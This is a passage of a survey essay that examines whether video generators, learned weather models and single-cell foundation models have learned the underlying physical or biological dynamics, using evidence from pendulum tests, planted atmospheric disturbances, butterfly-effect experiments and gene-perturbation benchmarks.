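There is also good evidence that large generators produce correct motion in situations their developers did not prepare them for. According to *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), for example, Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs with motion that respects gravity and conserves momentum. One kind of scene is weak evidence, but Holthusen and colleagues measured another by having Sora generate a video of a rubber block under compression and tracking the block's surface. Early in the compression, the stretching and squeezing agreed closely with a mechanical simulation. Later, the surface texture changed so much between frames that they could no longer follow individual points.

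The most thorough evidence comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned six large generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. None of the six could produce a normal swing before this training, so the result does not show an ability they already had. But the training only rewarded matching the videos and included no term for any physical law.

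Li, Wang and colleagues then tested three features of the motion, each of which requires a more complete description of a pendulum. All six generators reproduced the resonance, in which shaking at the lamp's natural frequency makes it swing most. Five kept the lamp on the circular arc that a rigid rod imposes. The same five also reproduced a subtler effect, which is that wide swings take longer than narrow ones. For a swing that starts at angle θ₀, in radians, the period is approximately

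T ≈ T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16)

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing. The period is therefore 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10.

This is impressive because the effect barely influenced the training error. The corrections that separate a real pendulum from the small-angle approximation made up only 0.74% of the squared motion in the training videos. The generators received two seconds of a true swing before continuing it, so they might have copied its period. But when Li, Wang and colleagues replaced those two seconds with an artificial swing that ended in the same position but whose period did not depend on its width, most of the lengthening of the period in wider swings remained.

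Five of the six generators failed when given only a single frame. HunyuanVideo left a lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees, although it continued a swing correctly from the same position after seeing two seconds of motion. It had learned how a swinging lamp moves but could not infer from one picture that the lamp was at rest and about to fall. A test that used only single frames would not have shown that it had learned these dynamics.

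The lamps also provide evidence that video models do more than imitate the nearest training example. Training covered pendulums with effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the tests included lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. Three of the generators always produced periods that matched a length below 0.81 metres for the shorter pendulum and above 1.51 metres for the longer one. The most accurate, Wan2.2, typically had an error of 6.3% or less, while the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away.

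Earlier training on ordinary video seems to be why Wan2.2 generalized better than models trained on the lamp videos alone. Li, Wang and colleagues trained two such models, which had only about half of Wan2.2's error on lamps like those in training. Yet they went beyond the training range in at most 18 of 36 tests, while Wan2.2 did so in all 36. When given a scene with three hanging objects, they merged the objects into one. The models with the lower error on familiar lamps had therefore learned less about pendulums in general. Kang's generators had also learned only from simulated videos, which may help explain why they failed at unfamiliar speeds.

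Wan2.2 also responded accurately in 60 of 63 cases when Li, Wang and colleagues intervened halfway through a video by halving, replacing or stopping the shaking. These interventions changed the outside input to the pendulum but not the pendulum itself. When they instead gave the generators a false number for the lamp's length, the period still matched the length visible in the picture. If other generators also take physical conditions mainly from the picture, that would help explain why a prompt for the Moon's gravity had so little effect.

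Sudden events remained difficult. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a version of Wan2.2 on videos of a block that rocks from edge to edge and loses speed each time it hits the floor. The model reproduced the rocking, but its block lost at most about a third as much speed at each impact as it should have. *Apple-π* (2026) likewise reports that video models do worse when a scene combines several physical laws, because the position and speed at the end of one stage have to carry over correctly into the next.

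## Weather: filling in missing data and responding to disturbances

Physicists know the equations that describe how air moves under pressure, gravity and the Earth's rotation, and how it gains and loses heat and moisture. Forecasting centres solve these equations approximately on supercomputers, so researchers can compare a learned model with a physics-based one as well as with real weather.

Data are also plentiful. Most learned weather models train on about 40 years of ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which is an estimate of past weather that scientists make by repeatedly correcting a physics-based model with observations. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues note in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that learned models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures of accuracy. Weather is therefore a good test of whether models that predict accurately have also learned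 the right dynamics.

### Filling in masked weather

*W-MAE* (2023) trained a masked autoencoder on weather maps with 75% of the patches hidden, then trained it further to forecast. Later that year, Lessig, Luise and colleagues used masking in *AtmoRep* to build what they called a general model of atmospheric dynamics. Their model receives a block of ERA5 data that typically covers 36 hours, five heights and an area of 1,800 by 3,600 kilometres. During training, they hid some patches of the block and distorted others by adding noise or lowering the resolution. They raised the hidden share from 25% to between 50% and 90%, depending on the quantity, and found that this improved the model's forecasts. They argue that heavy masking makes the model learn how conditions at different places and times are related, and hence the dynamics.

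AtmoRep filled in three consecutive hidden hours with about a tenth of the error of linear interpolation. Linear interpolation is a weak baseline for weather because it blends the maps before and after the gap, so a storm fades out in one place and appears in another instead of moving. A method that shifted the pattern along with the wind would have been a fairer comparison.

AtmoRep can also forecast when the patches at the end of the block are hidden. This is better evidence that it has learned the dynamics, since random masking would almost never hide a whole final time step. Without training specifically for forecasting, AtmoRep beat the European weather centre's physics-based model at very short range. With a little more training, it roughly matched Pangu-Weather, a leading learned model at the time.

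In *Prithvi WxC*, Schmude, Roy and colleagues (2024) combined masked reconstruction with forecasting in one training task. Their model, a NASA and IBM project, has 2.3 billion parameters and uses 160 variables from MERRA-2, NASA's reanalysis. Training hid half of the input, according to *Finetuning AI Foundation Models to Develop Subgrid-Scale Parameterizations* (2025). It hid whole windows as well as single patches, according to the survey *Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Weather Prediction* (2025).

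IBM (2024) announced that Prithvi WxC had accurately reconstructed global surface temperatures from a random 5% of the data. The company inferred only that the model might help with data assimilation, the process of combining scattered observations into a complete picture of the weather. That inference is reasonable, but filling in the other 95% may not have been hard. If the sample consisted of single grid points, the nearest visible one would be about 140 kilometres away on average at the equator. Temperature often changes little over that distance, and the usual temperature for each place and season would be a good first guess. IBM's announcement does not compare the model's results with estimates based on nearby points or on usual temperatures.

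*Global atmospheric data assimilation with multi-modal masked autoencoders* (2024) reports reconstructing all the data in a sample from 1.4% of it, because the model received 128 of 8,752 patches. But only about 1,750 of the 8,752 had complete data, so the model saw about 7% of the usable data.

Researchers have since used Prithvi WxC mainly as a starting point for other tools. *Finetuning AI Foundation Models to Develop Subgrid-Scale Parameterizations* adapts it to estimate the effects of gravity waves, ripples in the air too small for many climate models to represent. *Precipitation Downscaling Using Foundation Model-Conditioned Diffusion* (2026) leaves its encoder unchanged and uses the internal variables to help a diffusion model add detail to rainfall maps. *Prithvi-Precip* (2026) adds satellite observations to forecast rain. As with the wearable models, Prithvi WxC could be useful for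 these tasks without having learned the dynamics.

### A forecast for the wrong year

Lessig and colleagues make a stronger claim, that AtmoRep can produce counterfactuals. The model receives the date and location along with the weather. The researchers gave it weather from 2017–2022 labelled with dates from 1979–1984 and had it forecast three hours ahead. They looked at vorticity, a measure of how fast the air is spinning, because its distribution near the ground differs between the two periods in ERA5.

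The false label shifted the distribution of forecasts towards that of the earlier period, which shows that the model used the label, but the shift was smaller than the real difference between the periods. Lessig and colleagues suggest this was partly because the starting weather still carried traces of its true period. They also caution that the method requires starting weather that could plausibly have occurred in the false year.

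The experiment shows that AtmoRep learned an association between the year and the weather, which is much less than a causal counterfactual. Nobody can set the year, and many things changed between the two periods, including the climate and the instruments that supply ERA5 with observations. The model receives no information about which of these changes caused the shift. The comparison also covers only the overall distribution of billions of values, so it doesn't show that any single forecast describes how that day's weather would have developed in 1980.

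### Planting a disturbance

A more direct way to test for dynamics is to disturb a model's atmosphere and watch what happens. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather, which learned from ERA5 to predict the weather one step ahead. They started from the average weather for a season. Real weather never looks like this average, and the model would normally move away from it, so they subtracted that drift at every step:

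x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here N is the trained network, x̄ is the average weather and f is an optional change added at each step. If x starts at x̄ and f is zero, x stays at x̄. Any change after a disturbance must therefore be the model's response to it.

Hakim and Masanam chose four disturbances whose effects are well known from theory and observation.

| Disturbance | Expected response | Pangu-Weather's response |
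|---|---|---|
| Weak, steady heating near the equator | A particular wind pattern near the heating, and waves that spread to higher latitudes | Both appeared, with larger waves in the winter hemisphere |
| A trough of low pressure high above the western Pacific | A storm at the surface to its east, and further disturbances downstream | Both appeared, along with small polar storms |
| A similar trough, but with no matching wind or temperature | Air flows towards the low, then turns until it circles it | The wind turned over about six hours |
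| A weak low over the tropical Atlantic | A hurricane, if the low is strong enough and the air is moist | Lows deeper than about 5 hectopascals grew quickly |

The third test is perhaps the most convincing. Away from the equator, wind normally blows along lines of equal pressure, because the Earth's rotation deflects air that would otherwise flow straight into a low. Hakim and Masanam removed the wind, leaving a state the atmosphere rarely comes close to. After one hour, air was flowing into the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, the wind had turned clockwise and reached about 10 metres per second, and after six it was nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. This timing is about right for a latitude of 40 degrees. When they moved the low to the equator, where the deflection vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

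These results are stronger evidence of learned dynamics than a forecast score because the inputs are unlike the training data. A model that only matched each day's map to similar past maps would have had no good match. The effects of a local disturbance also spread outwards from its source. Hakim and Masanam had expected that, in a model that only matched maps, a local disturbance would change the weather across the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented this.

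However, the responses match published research mostly in form. Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so they could not say whether the responses were the right size. They also built the Pacific trough and the Atlantic low from statistical patterns in real weather, so each disturbance was locally realistic even though the calm background was not.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed all water vapour from the air around a low that had grown into a hurricane, and this time it quickly decayed. This is physically correct, since hurricanes get their energy from the heat released when vapour condenses. But hurricanes occur only in moist air in the training data, so a model could have learned that association without representing the release of heat.

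All four tests intervene on the state. Even the steady heating adds a little warmth to the network's output after each step, and the network stays the same. Good responses therefore don't show what the model would do if the rule changed, for example if the Earth rotated more slowly.

### The growth of tiny errors

Another test of the response to disturbances had a very different result. Weather forecasts get worse with time because small errors in the starting conditions grow. If the errors doubled every day, making them a thousand times smaller would extend the useful forecast by about ten days, and with good enough measurements people could forecast any distance ahead.

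Physics-based simulations show that there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because very small errors grow much faster than large ones. The small errors start in thunderstorms and other areas of rising moist air, then spread until they alter weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Each improvement in the measurements therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added three days, and each later one added half as much as the last, even perfect measurements could add no more than six days in total. Meteorologists call this the *butterfly effect*. It is a stronger property than ordinary chaos, in which small errors grow at a rate that doesn't depend on their size.

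Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, gave Pangu-Weather several almost identical starting states and measured how quickly the forecasts diverged. When the initial differences were as large as today's measurement errors, they grew much as they would in a physics-based model. Tiny differences, however, did not show the rapid early growth they should have, which would wrongly suggest that there is no limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast.

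In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), they later repeated the test on six learned models, including Pangu-Weather, for one day in June 2021. The forecasts' starting conditions differed by a thousandth of normal measurement uncertainty. In a detailed physics-based simulation, typical wind differences between forecasts grew about 300-fold in 12 hours (about a 100,000-fold increase in variance). Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model, showed no such growth.

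GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some fast growth in the differences between forecasts, but it came from numerical noise. In the physics-based simulation the early differences appeared where it was raining, and in the learned models they did not. For FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. Someone who measured only the growth rate might have concluded that these models had learned the butterfly effect.

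The failure has little effect on everyday forecasts. Sidik (2023) explains in *AI meets its match* that measurement errors are still too large for the butterfly effect to limit forecasts. For the same reason, forecast scores do not reveal the failure.

### Why an accurate model can lack the butterfly effect

Selz and Craig suspect that the models lack the butterfly effect because of their training data. The errors in a reanalysis are about a thousand times as large as the differences they tested, so it contains almost no information about the effects of such tiny differences. Most of the models were also trained to reduce squared or absolute error. With squared error, the best prediction is the average over all the true states consistent with the recorded one. Two nearly identical inputs have nearly the same average, so a model that learned this task perfectly should give them similar forecasts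 and show no butterfly effect.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues agree that the data are responsible, but they point to the small and fast motions that the data leave out. They tested this with another of Edward Lorenz's models, a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained six forecasting networks with the same design and squared-error loss, and varied only the variables and time steps in the data.

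Networks that learned from the slow variables at long time steps forecast well but had no butterfly effect. Networks that learned from every variable at the shortest time step showed fast growth of small differences, much like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The simulated data contained no measurement errors, so these are not needed to explain the missing effect. Squared error alone cannot be the cause either, since all the networks used it.

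The forecasts are good because a network can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without representing the small motions themselves, and so avoids the rapid errors they produce. But leaving out small motions does not always prevent these errors. Selz and Craig's physics-based model still showed the butterfly effect qualitatively on an 80-kilometre grid, where it was about as smooth as the learned models. Its equations and approximate treatment of storms were enough to make errors grow quickly, whereas a network has to learn that behaviour from the data.

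Pangu-Weather allows a similar comparison because it has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one on its own. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network showed rapid growth that depended on the size of the initial difference, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the rapid growth only "butterfly-like" because it was not fully realistic: it did not reliably start where it was raining, and it produced too much variation at the smallest scales.

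As with the orbit models, the better forecaster behaved less like the true system. This tradeoff may be acceptable in weather forecasting, since most users want to know about the large scales.

### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. Physics-based models can't run backwards for long, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences over time. Reversing the calculation magnifies those differences, so tiny errors soon overwhelm it. Yet on ERA5, a learned model gave useful "backcasts" for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts by the same kind of network.

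Missing detail again seems to be the cause. In the simplified atmosphere, backward prediction worked when the networks learned only from slow variables at long time steps, and failed quickly when the data were complete. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compare the first case to a video, which plays backwards as easily as forwards. They do not conclude that weather models learn only in this way, and they cite the planted disturbances as some of the evidence that such models capture some of the dynamics.

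### Energy in the right amounts

Newer models produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. This removes the explanation based on averaging, so we might expect them to do better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these models with the European centre's physics-based forecasts, using the same day in June 2021 and 50 forecasts from each model.

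In all four models (NeuralGCM-ENS, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and GenCast), differences between forecasts spread from smaller to larger scales over time, as they should. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM-ENS began with too little variation and did not show the expected rapid growth. The results at this scale are weaker evidence about the other three models, because their forecasts already differed by about as much as they ever would, leaving no room for rapid growth. Selz and Craig had tested an earlier version of FourCastNet, as well as GenCast with its random input held fixed, and found no realistic butterfly effect in either.

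Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues also measured how much wind energy each model had at each scale, and how those amounts changed. In the atmosphere, energy moves on balance from smaller to larger scales. The three purely learned models had realistic amounts of energy but did not reproduce this transfer at scales below about 800 kilometres. NeuralGCM-ENS had too little energy at the smaller scales but reproduced the transfer, which is unsurprising because part of it solves the fluid equations directly. This resembles the result for the nerve cell, where models could have accurate gate values that changed at the wrong rates.

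### Storms stronger than any in training

Planted disturbances test a model on unfamiliar combinations of fairly ordinary conditions, whereas Sun and colleagues (2025) tested one on unfamiliar extremes in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is a physically possible event stronger than anything on record. Since nobody has data on such storms, the researchers simulated the situation by removing the strongest tropical cyclones from the model's training data and then testing it on storms of that strength.

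The model could not forecast the stronger storms accurately, although its forecasts of ordinary weather were about as good as before. It had therefore not learned a rule from weaker storms that extended to stronger ones, much as the video generators failed on balls moving slower or faster than those in their training data. An average score over all weather would not have revealed this failure, because such storms are rare.

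The model did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean region in the training data. It then had some skill at forecasting strong storms in that region. Hassanzadeh and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, use "translocation" for this kind of learning from dynamically similar events in other places. The result shows that the model had learned something about strong storms that does not depend on location. A law of motion would provide this, and would also cover storm strengths that occur nowhere in the data.

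Later evidence is mixed. In 2026, Sun and colleagues used translocation to explain forecasts of Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rain, while Zhang and colleagues reported that physics-based models outperform learned ones on record-breaking extremes. These findings are compatible because weather that sets a record in one city may be ordinary somewhere else.

The question matters in practice because researchers also want to use models to generate hypothetical extreme storms for planning. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the weather before Hurricane Fiona that would send it towards the east coast of the United States, which Hurricane Sandy hit in 2012. The resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Such a storm is a useful warning only if the weather model behaves correctly at that strength, and Sun and colleagues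 found that a learned model can fail for storms that strong.

### What carries over to masked models

Almost all the models in these tests learned to predict the next state of the atmosphere, so the results do not apply directly to AtmoRep or Prithvi WxC. The good responses to planted disturbances are the least certain to carry over to masked models, because a masked model can often locate a storm from its positions before and after the gap and so has less need for the rule that moves it. The success of backcasting shows that later weather contains a lot of information about earlier weather, at least in reanalysis data. Training in both directions might still teach a model more about the dynamics, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues found no improvement from it in a preliminary experiment.

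The failures are more likely to carry over to AtmoRep and Prithvi WxC, because they seem to come largely from the data. Both models also learned from reanalyses, which leave out the small motions where the butterfly effect begins. Masking cannot restore information that the records never contained. In principle, a long enough history can reveal some missing variables, but only if the system is observable and the measurements are precise enough to show those variables' effects.

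Researchers could also add disturbances to a masked model's input if they hid everything after the disturbance. Any later hours left visible would show weather in which the disturbance had never happened. The model could then fill the gap smoothly by making the disturbance fade away, whether or not it had learned how a real one would spread.

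## Cells: from masked gene expression to the effects of genetic changes

Researchers can't plant a disturbance in the real weather, so they use theory and simulation to judge how a weather model responds to one. Biologists, however, routinely switch off one gene in thousands of living cells and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. The results give a direct test of whether a model has learned how genes affect one another.

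### Filling in missing genes

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the amount of RNA measures the gene's activity, or *expression*. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each of about 20,000 genes in one cell at a time. *Single-cell foundation models* learn from millions of cells measured this way. Training typically hides the values of some genes, and the model estimates them from the rest. The details vary; Geneformer, for example, replaces the counts with a ranked list of genes and learns to name the missing ones. *The Landscape of Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Ding, 2026) describes the aim as learning representations of cellular states that transfer across tissues and conditions.

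Some genes produce proteins that switch other genes on or off. Researchers hope that a model can fill in missing expression values well only if it has learned this regulation, and that it can then predict the effect of switching a gene off. According to the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, researchers simulate switching a gene off by setting its expression to zero in the input and reading the model's estimates for the other genes.

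A model trained to reconstruct masked gene expression may not be able to predict the effects of genetic changes. The expression of two genes can rise and fall together because a third gene controls both, so data from undisturbed cells don't determine how switching one off would affect the other. Sequencing destroys the cell, so each cell is measured only once, and the data contain no record of a change in one gene's expression followed by a change in another's.

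Zeros in the data are also ambiguous. If the method catches an average of one RNA molecule per cell from some gene, about 37% of cells will show none by chance, even if the gene is equally active in all of them. A model trained on such data should therefore learn that a zero is weak evidence that a gene is off, but a simulated knockout uses a zero to mean that the gene is definitely off.

### Seven models against simple rules

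The developers of two of these models, scGPT and scFoundation, reported that their models could predict the effects of genetic changes. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested both and five other models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Three of the five, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE, are also foundation models but were not designed for the task, so the researchers added a linear step that turns their internal variables into gene expression. The other two were GEARS, which uses a database of gene functions, and CPA, an autoencoder. The researchers compared the models with four simple rules.

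| Rule | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The expression of untouched cells | No model was better at finding surprising effects of gene pairs |
| Additive | The sum of two separately measured effects | All seven models had substantially larger errors |
| Mean | The average over all the genetic changes in the training data | No model was consistently better |
| Linear model | Similar effects for genes that behave alike | No model was consistently better |

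The first two rules were for changes to two genes at once. In K562, a line of leukaemia cells, biologists had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the models on all the single activations and half of the pairs, tested their predictions for the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. They measured error as the distance between predicted and observed expression across the 1,000 most active genes.

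For genes A and B, the additive rule is

prediction = (expression with A) + (expression with B) − (expression with neither)

The values are logarithms, so if A doubles the activity of a third gene and B triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold rise. The rule uses no data on pairs, while the models had learned from 62 pairs.

By definition, the additive rule can't predict a *genetic interaction*, in which two changes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. A model predicts an interaction when its estimate is far from the sum. The no-change rule therefore predicts one wherever the two single effects add up to something large, and no model found the real interactions better than this rule did. The models mostly predicted combined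 effects weaker than the sum. They rarely predicted stronger ones, and those predictions were seldom right.

This is partly because the predictions hardly depended on which genes the experiment had changed. For most measured genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave the same prediction whatever the change. The predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied, but much less than the real responses.

The other two rules were for single genes that the training data had never shown being switched down. This test used three datasets, two from K562 and one from RPE1, a line of cells from the retina, with 368 held-out changes in all. It left out CPA, which was not designed for new genes, and scFoundation, which needed genes that most of the data lacked. The linear model is

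Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Each column of Y is the cells' average expression after one genetic change, and b is the mean expression over all the genetic changes in the training data. G holds ten numbers describing each measured gene, and P holds ten describing each gene that the experimenters turned down. The numbers in G and P come from the main patterns of variation in the training data, and training fits the 100 numbers in W.

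Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair. They asked the developers of every model to check their code, and they gave UCE and scBERT the true values of the altered genes, which could have helped those two models. But they used only four datasets and limited fine-tuning to three days. Geneformer was also tested on a leukaemia line, although its developers had deliberately left cancer cells out of its training data.

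The earlier, more favourable results came from easier comparisons. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with CPA, the no-change rule and a linear network model on single genes, but not with the mean. The linear model in scGPT's own evaluation seems to have predicted no change for any new gene.

Other groups have found similar results. Simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT in *Systema*, which covers ten datasets and five cell lines. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline beats the leading deep-learning models.

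### What masked training contributes

These comparisons mix two questions: whether filling in masked gene expression in undisturbed cells teaches a model the effects of interventions, and whether a model trained on interventions can predict new ones. Most of the models tested had learned from both kinds of data, so a failure could come from either stage of training.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues came closest to testing the first question on its own. They took the descriptions of genes that scGPT and scFoundation had learned in pretraining and used them as G in the linear model. This model beat the mean, so the descriptions contain some information about the effects of turning a gene down. It did not consistently beat the linear model whose descriptions came from the experiment's own data.

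They then took P from intervention experiments on the other cell line instead, so that responses measured in RPE1 helped to predict responses in K562, and vice versa. This was the only approach that consistently beat all the others. Pretraining on large collections of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit over random descriptions of the genes.

This evidence suggests that masked training by itself teaches a model little about interventions, but the question isn't settled. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several newer benchmarks that include measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

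### What the error measures reward

The mean is hard to beat partly because of how researchers score predictions. Suppose that switching off a gene changes the expression of 20 of 1,000 measured genes by 0.3 each, and that measurement noise has a variance of 0.01 per gene. Predicting the mean, which misses all 20 changes, gives an expected total squared error of 11.8, with 10 from the noise and 1.8 from the missed changes. A perfect prediction would still score 10. A model that captures all 20 changes but adds a typical error of 0.05 to every gene scores 12.5, which is worse than predicting the mean.

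*PerturBench* (2024) criticizes several benchmarks, including an early version of the one by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, for using only squared error. The published version of that benchmark adds the correlation between predicted and observed changes relative to untouched cells, which doesn't depend on the size of the predicted changes. The overall result was the same.

That correlation can be high even when a model predicts nothing specific to the altered gene, because cells with any genetic change tend to differ from untouched cells in some of the same ways. If the shared part of the response is as large as the part specific to each gene, and the two are unrelated, then predicting only the shared part gives a correlation of 0.71 for every gene. *Systema* therefore measures changes from the average altered cell, which removes the shared part, so a model that predicts the same response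 for every gene gets no credit. *scDFM* (2026) has adopted this correction, and *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses the same kind of reference point.

The choice of genes to score also matters. In a talk on their benchmark, Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) noted that noise can dominate a score based on all genes. Scoring only the genes that changed most emphasizes real effects, but it leaves out every gene that should have stayed the same, so the score doesn't penalize a model for wrongly predicting changes in those genes.

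All this weakens the result for single genes more than the result for pairs. The additive rule makes a different prediction for each pair, so predicting the average can't explain its success.

A model that passes a corrected test may still have learned something fairly crude. If switching off different genes causes much the same response at different strengths, a model that predicts only the strength will do well even when researchers subtract the average. This may be a problem in practice. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) describes a related study that used data from the Virtual Cell Challenge, an annual prediction contest, and found that the size of the response was the main signal for held-out genes. Predicting how strongly a cell reacts to the loss of a gene is useful, but it doesn't show that a model has learned which genes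 that gene controls.

### The first Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, started the contest in 2025. Teams received measured responses to some genetic changes in human embryonic stem cells and had to predict the responses to others in the same cells. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 300 teams made final submissions, and that almost all models did worse than the baseline on average error across all genes. The scoring did not penalise this, so the leading teams focused on the other two measures: whether a model's predictions for different genes could be told apart, and whether it identified the genes that changed.

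The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a pretrained model with ordinary statistics, including how often each gene had changed in the training data. The team said purely AI-based approaches had not consistently beaten statistical baselines. A statistical method that combined results from other cell lines came third.

Contestants also raised their scores in ways that had little to do with biology. Exaggerating every predicted change improved the score for telling genes apart. According to claudiachu99's *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, some teams scored higher by submitting untouched cells as raw counts and altered cells as logarithms.

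Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) reports that the company's team came third in a separate ranking on seven measures, partly by giving its model the number of cells measured in each experiment. Measuring more cells makes smaller changes statistically detectable, so this number helps to predict how many genes will appear to have changed, whatever the altered gene does.

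### Moving a known effect to a new cell

The 2026 contest was harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams received only data from undisturbed cells in six cell lines and a list of genes to turn down. Three of the cell lines were for a public leaderboard and three were for the final. Teams could train on any other data. Scoring combined six measures so that teams would gain less by exploiting any one of them.

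Illumina (2026), a maker of sequencing machines, announced its victory on 19 November. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the scores as 0.440 for Illumina, 0.335 for FlowState (a team of two independent researchers) and 0.326 for the drug company Xaira. Only 0.02 separated second place from seventh.

Experimenters had already reduced the expression of 277 of the 300 listed genes in K562 cells and 298 in two other cell lines, and those results were public. The teams therefore mostly had to predict how a known effect would differ in a new type of cell. A blog post by ekernf01, *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025*, points out that this kind of task is easier than predicting the effect of a gene that nobody has switched off in any cell.

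All top five teams started from measured responses in other cells and adjusted them to the new cell. Illumina used its own atlas of genetic changes in more than 200 cell lines, and weighted past experiments with methods that medical researchers use to combine trials. FlowState cleaned and combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies, and used no pretrained model. Xaira used a large model trained on more than 37 million cells by a method that includes masking, but combined the model's output with measured responses and corrected the result statistically.

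DeepTech深科技 reports that Arc analyzed the ten best models on the leaderboard and found that their predictions varied too little between cell lines. When experimenters reduced the expression of the same gene in different cell lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. The models' predictions for those lines had similarities between 0.77 and 0.89, so the models captured what the cells have in common better than what is particular to each.

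Measurement noise could explain some of the gap, because it makes real responses look less alike. If two runs of the same experiment had a correlation of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.79 between cell lines would appear as 0.55. But David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models don't yet add much to a direct measurement from another cell line.

The models also predicted too many effects. In the leaderboard data, reducing one gene's expression significantly changed that of 22 to 44 others in a typical experiment. Illumina's model typically predicted about 500 changes and Xaira's about 130. The winning model's count was far too high, which suggests that the combined score penalizes false positives only lightly.

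Copying an effect from a similar cell is interpolation between experiments instead of between neighbouring measurements. It is a sensible way to predict an intervention's effect, and it works because the source data record interventions, but it doesn't require a model of how a change in one gene leads to a change in another. In a related task, predicting how new groups of cells respond to a familiar stimulus, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a method without a neural network matched or beat deep models on four datasets.

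### Learning what differs from the average

The best and most recent evidence that a large model can predict the effects of new interventions comes from *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, December 2026). CellGemma is a Google language model trained on 564 million cell profiles, then fine-tuned on data covering 15,905 drugs, genetic changes and other interventions. The main change is in its training target. The model learns how each response departs from the average response, so it can't reduce its training error just by reproducing the average.

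The researchers tested CellGemma in 32 settings, holding out some interventions, cells or both in each. They compared the correlation between predicted and observed changes with the highest achievable correlation, which is limited because repeated experiments don't agree perfectly. CellGemma reached 49% of that maximum, compared with 33% for the mean response and 31% for the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage. These are the correlations for some of the settings.

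| What training held out | CellGemma | Mean response |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, in liver cancer cells (HepG2) | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Genes, in leukaemia cells (K562) | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Genes, in retinal cells (RPE1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Genes, in Virtual Cell Challenge data | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Pairs of genes, each seen singly | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Drugs, in the Tahoe collection | 0.56 | 0.26 |

For new genes, the model beats the mean in every row, but predicting the mean alone would achieve most of its score. The model's gain over the mean is much larger for new drugs, perhaps because many of them resemble drugs in the training data. For pairs of genes with known single effects, the model should be compared with the additive rule instead of the mean. That rule outperformed all seven models in 2025, but this comparison did not include it.

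CellGemma therefore supports a positive answer to the second question, about models trained on interventions, but it doesn't change the answer to the first. The model learned by predicting the next item in a sequence instead of filling in masked genes. It was also tested after training on thousands of interventions, so its scores don't show how much it learned from undisturbed cells.

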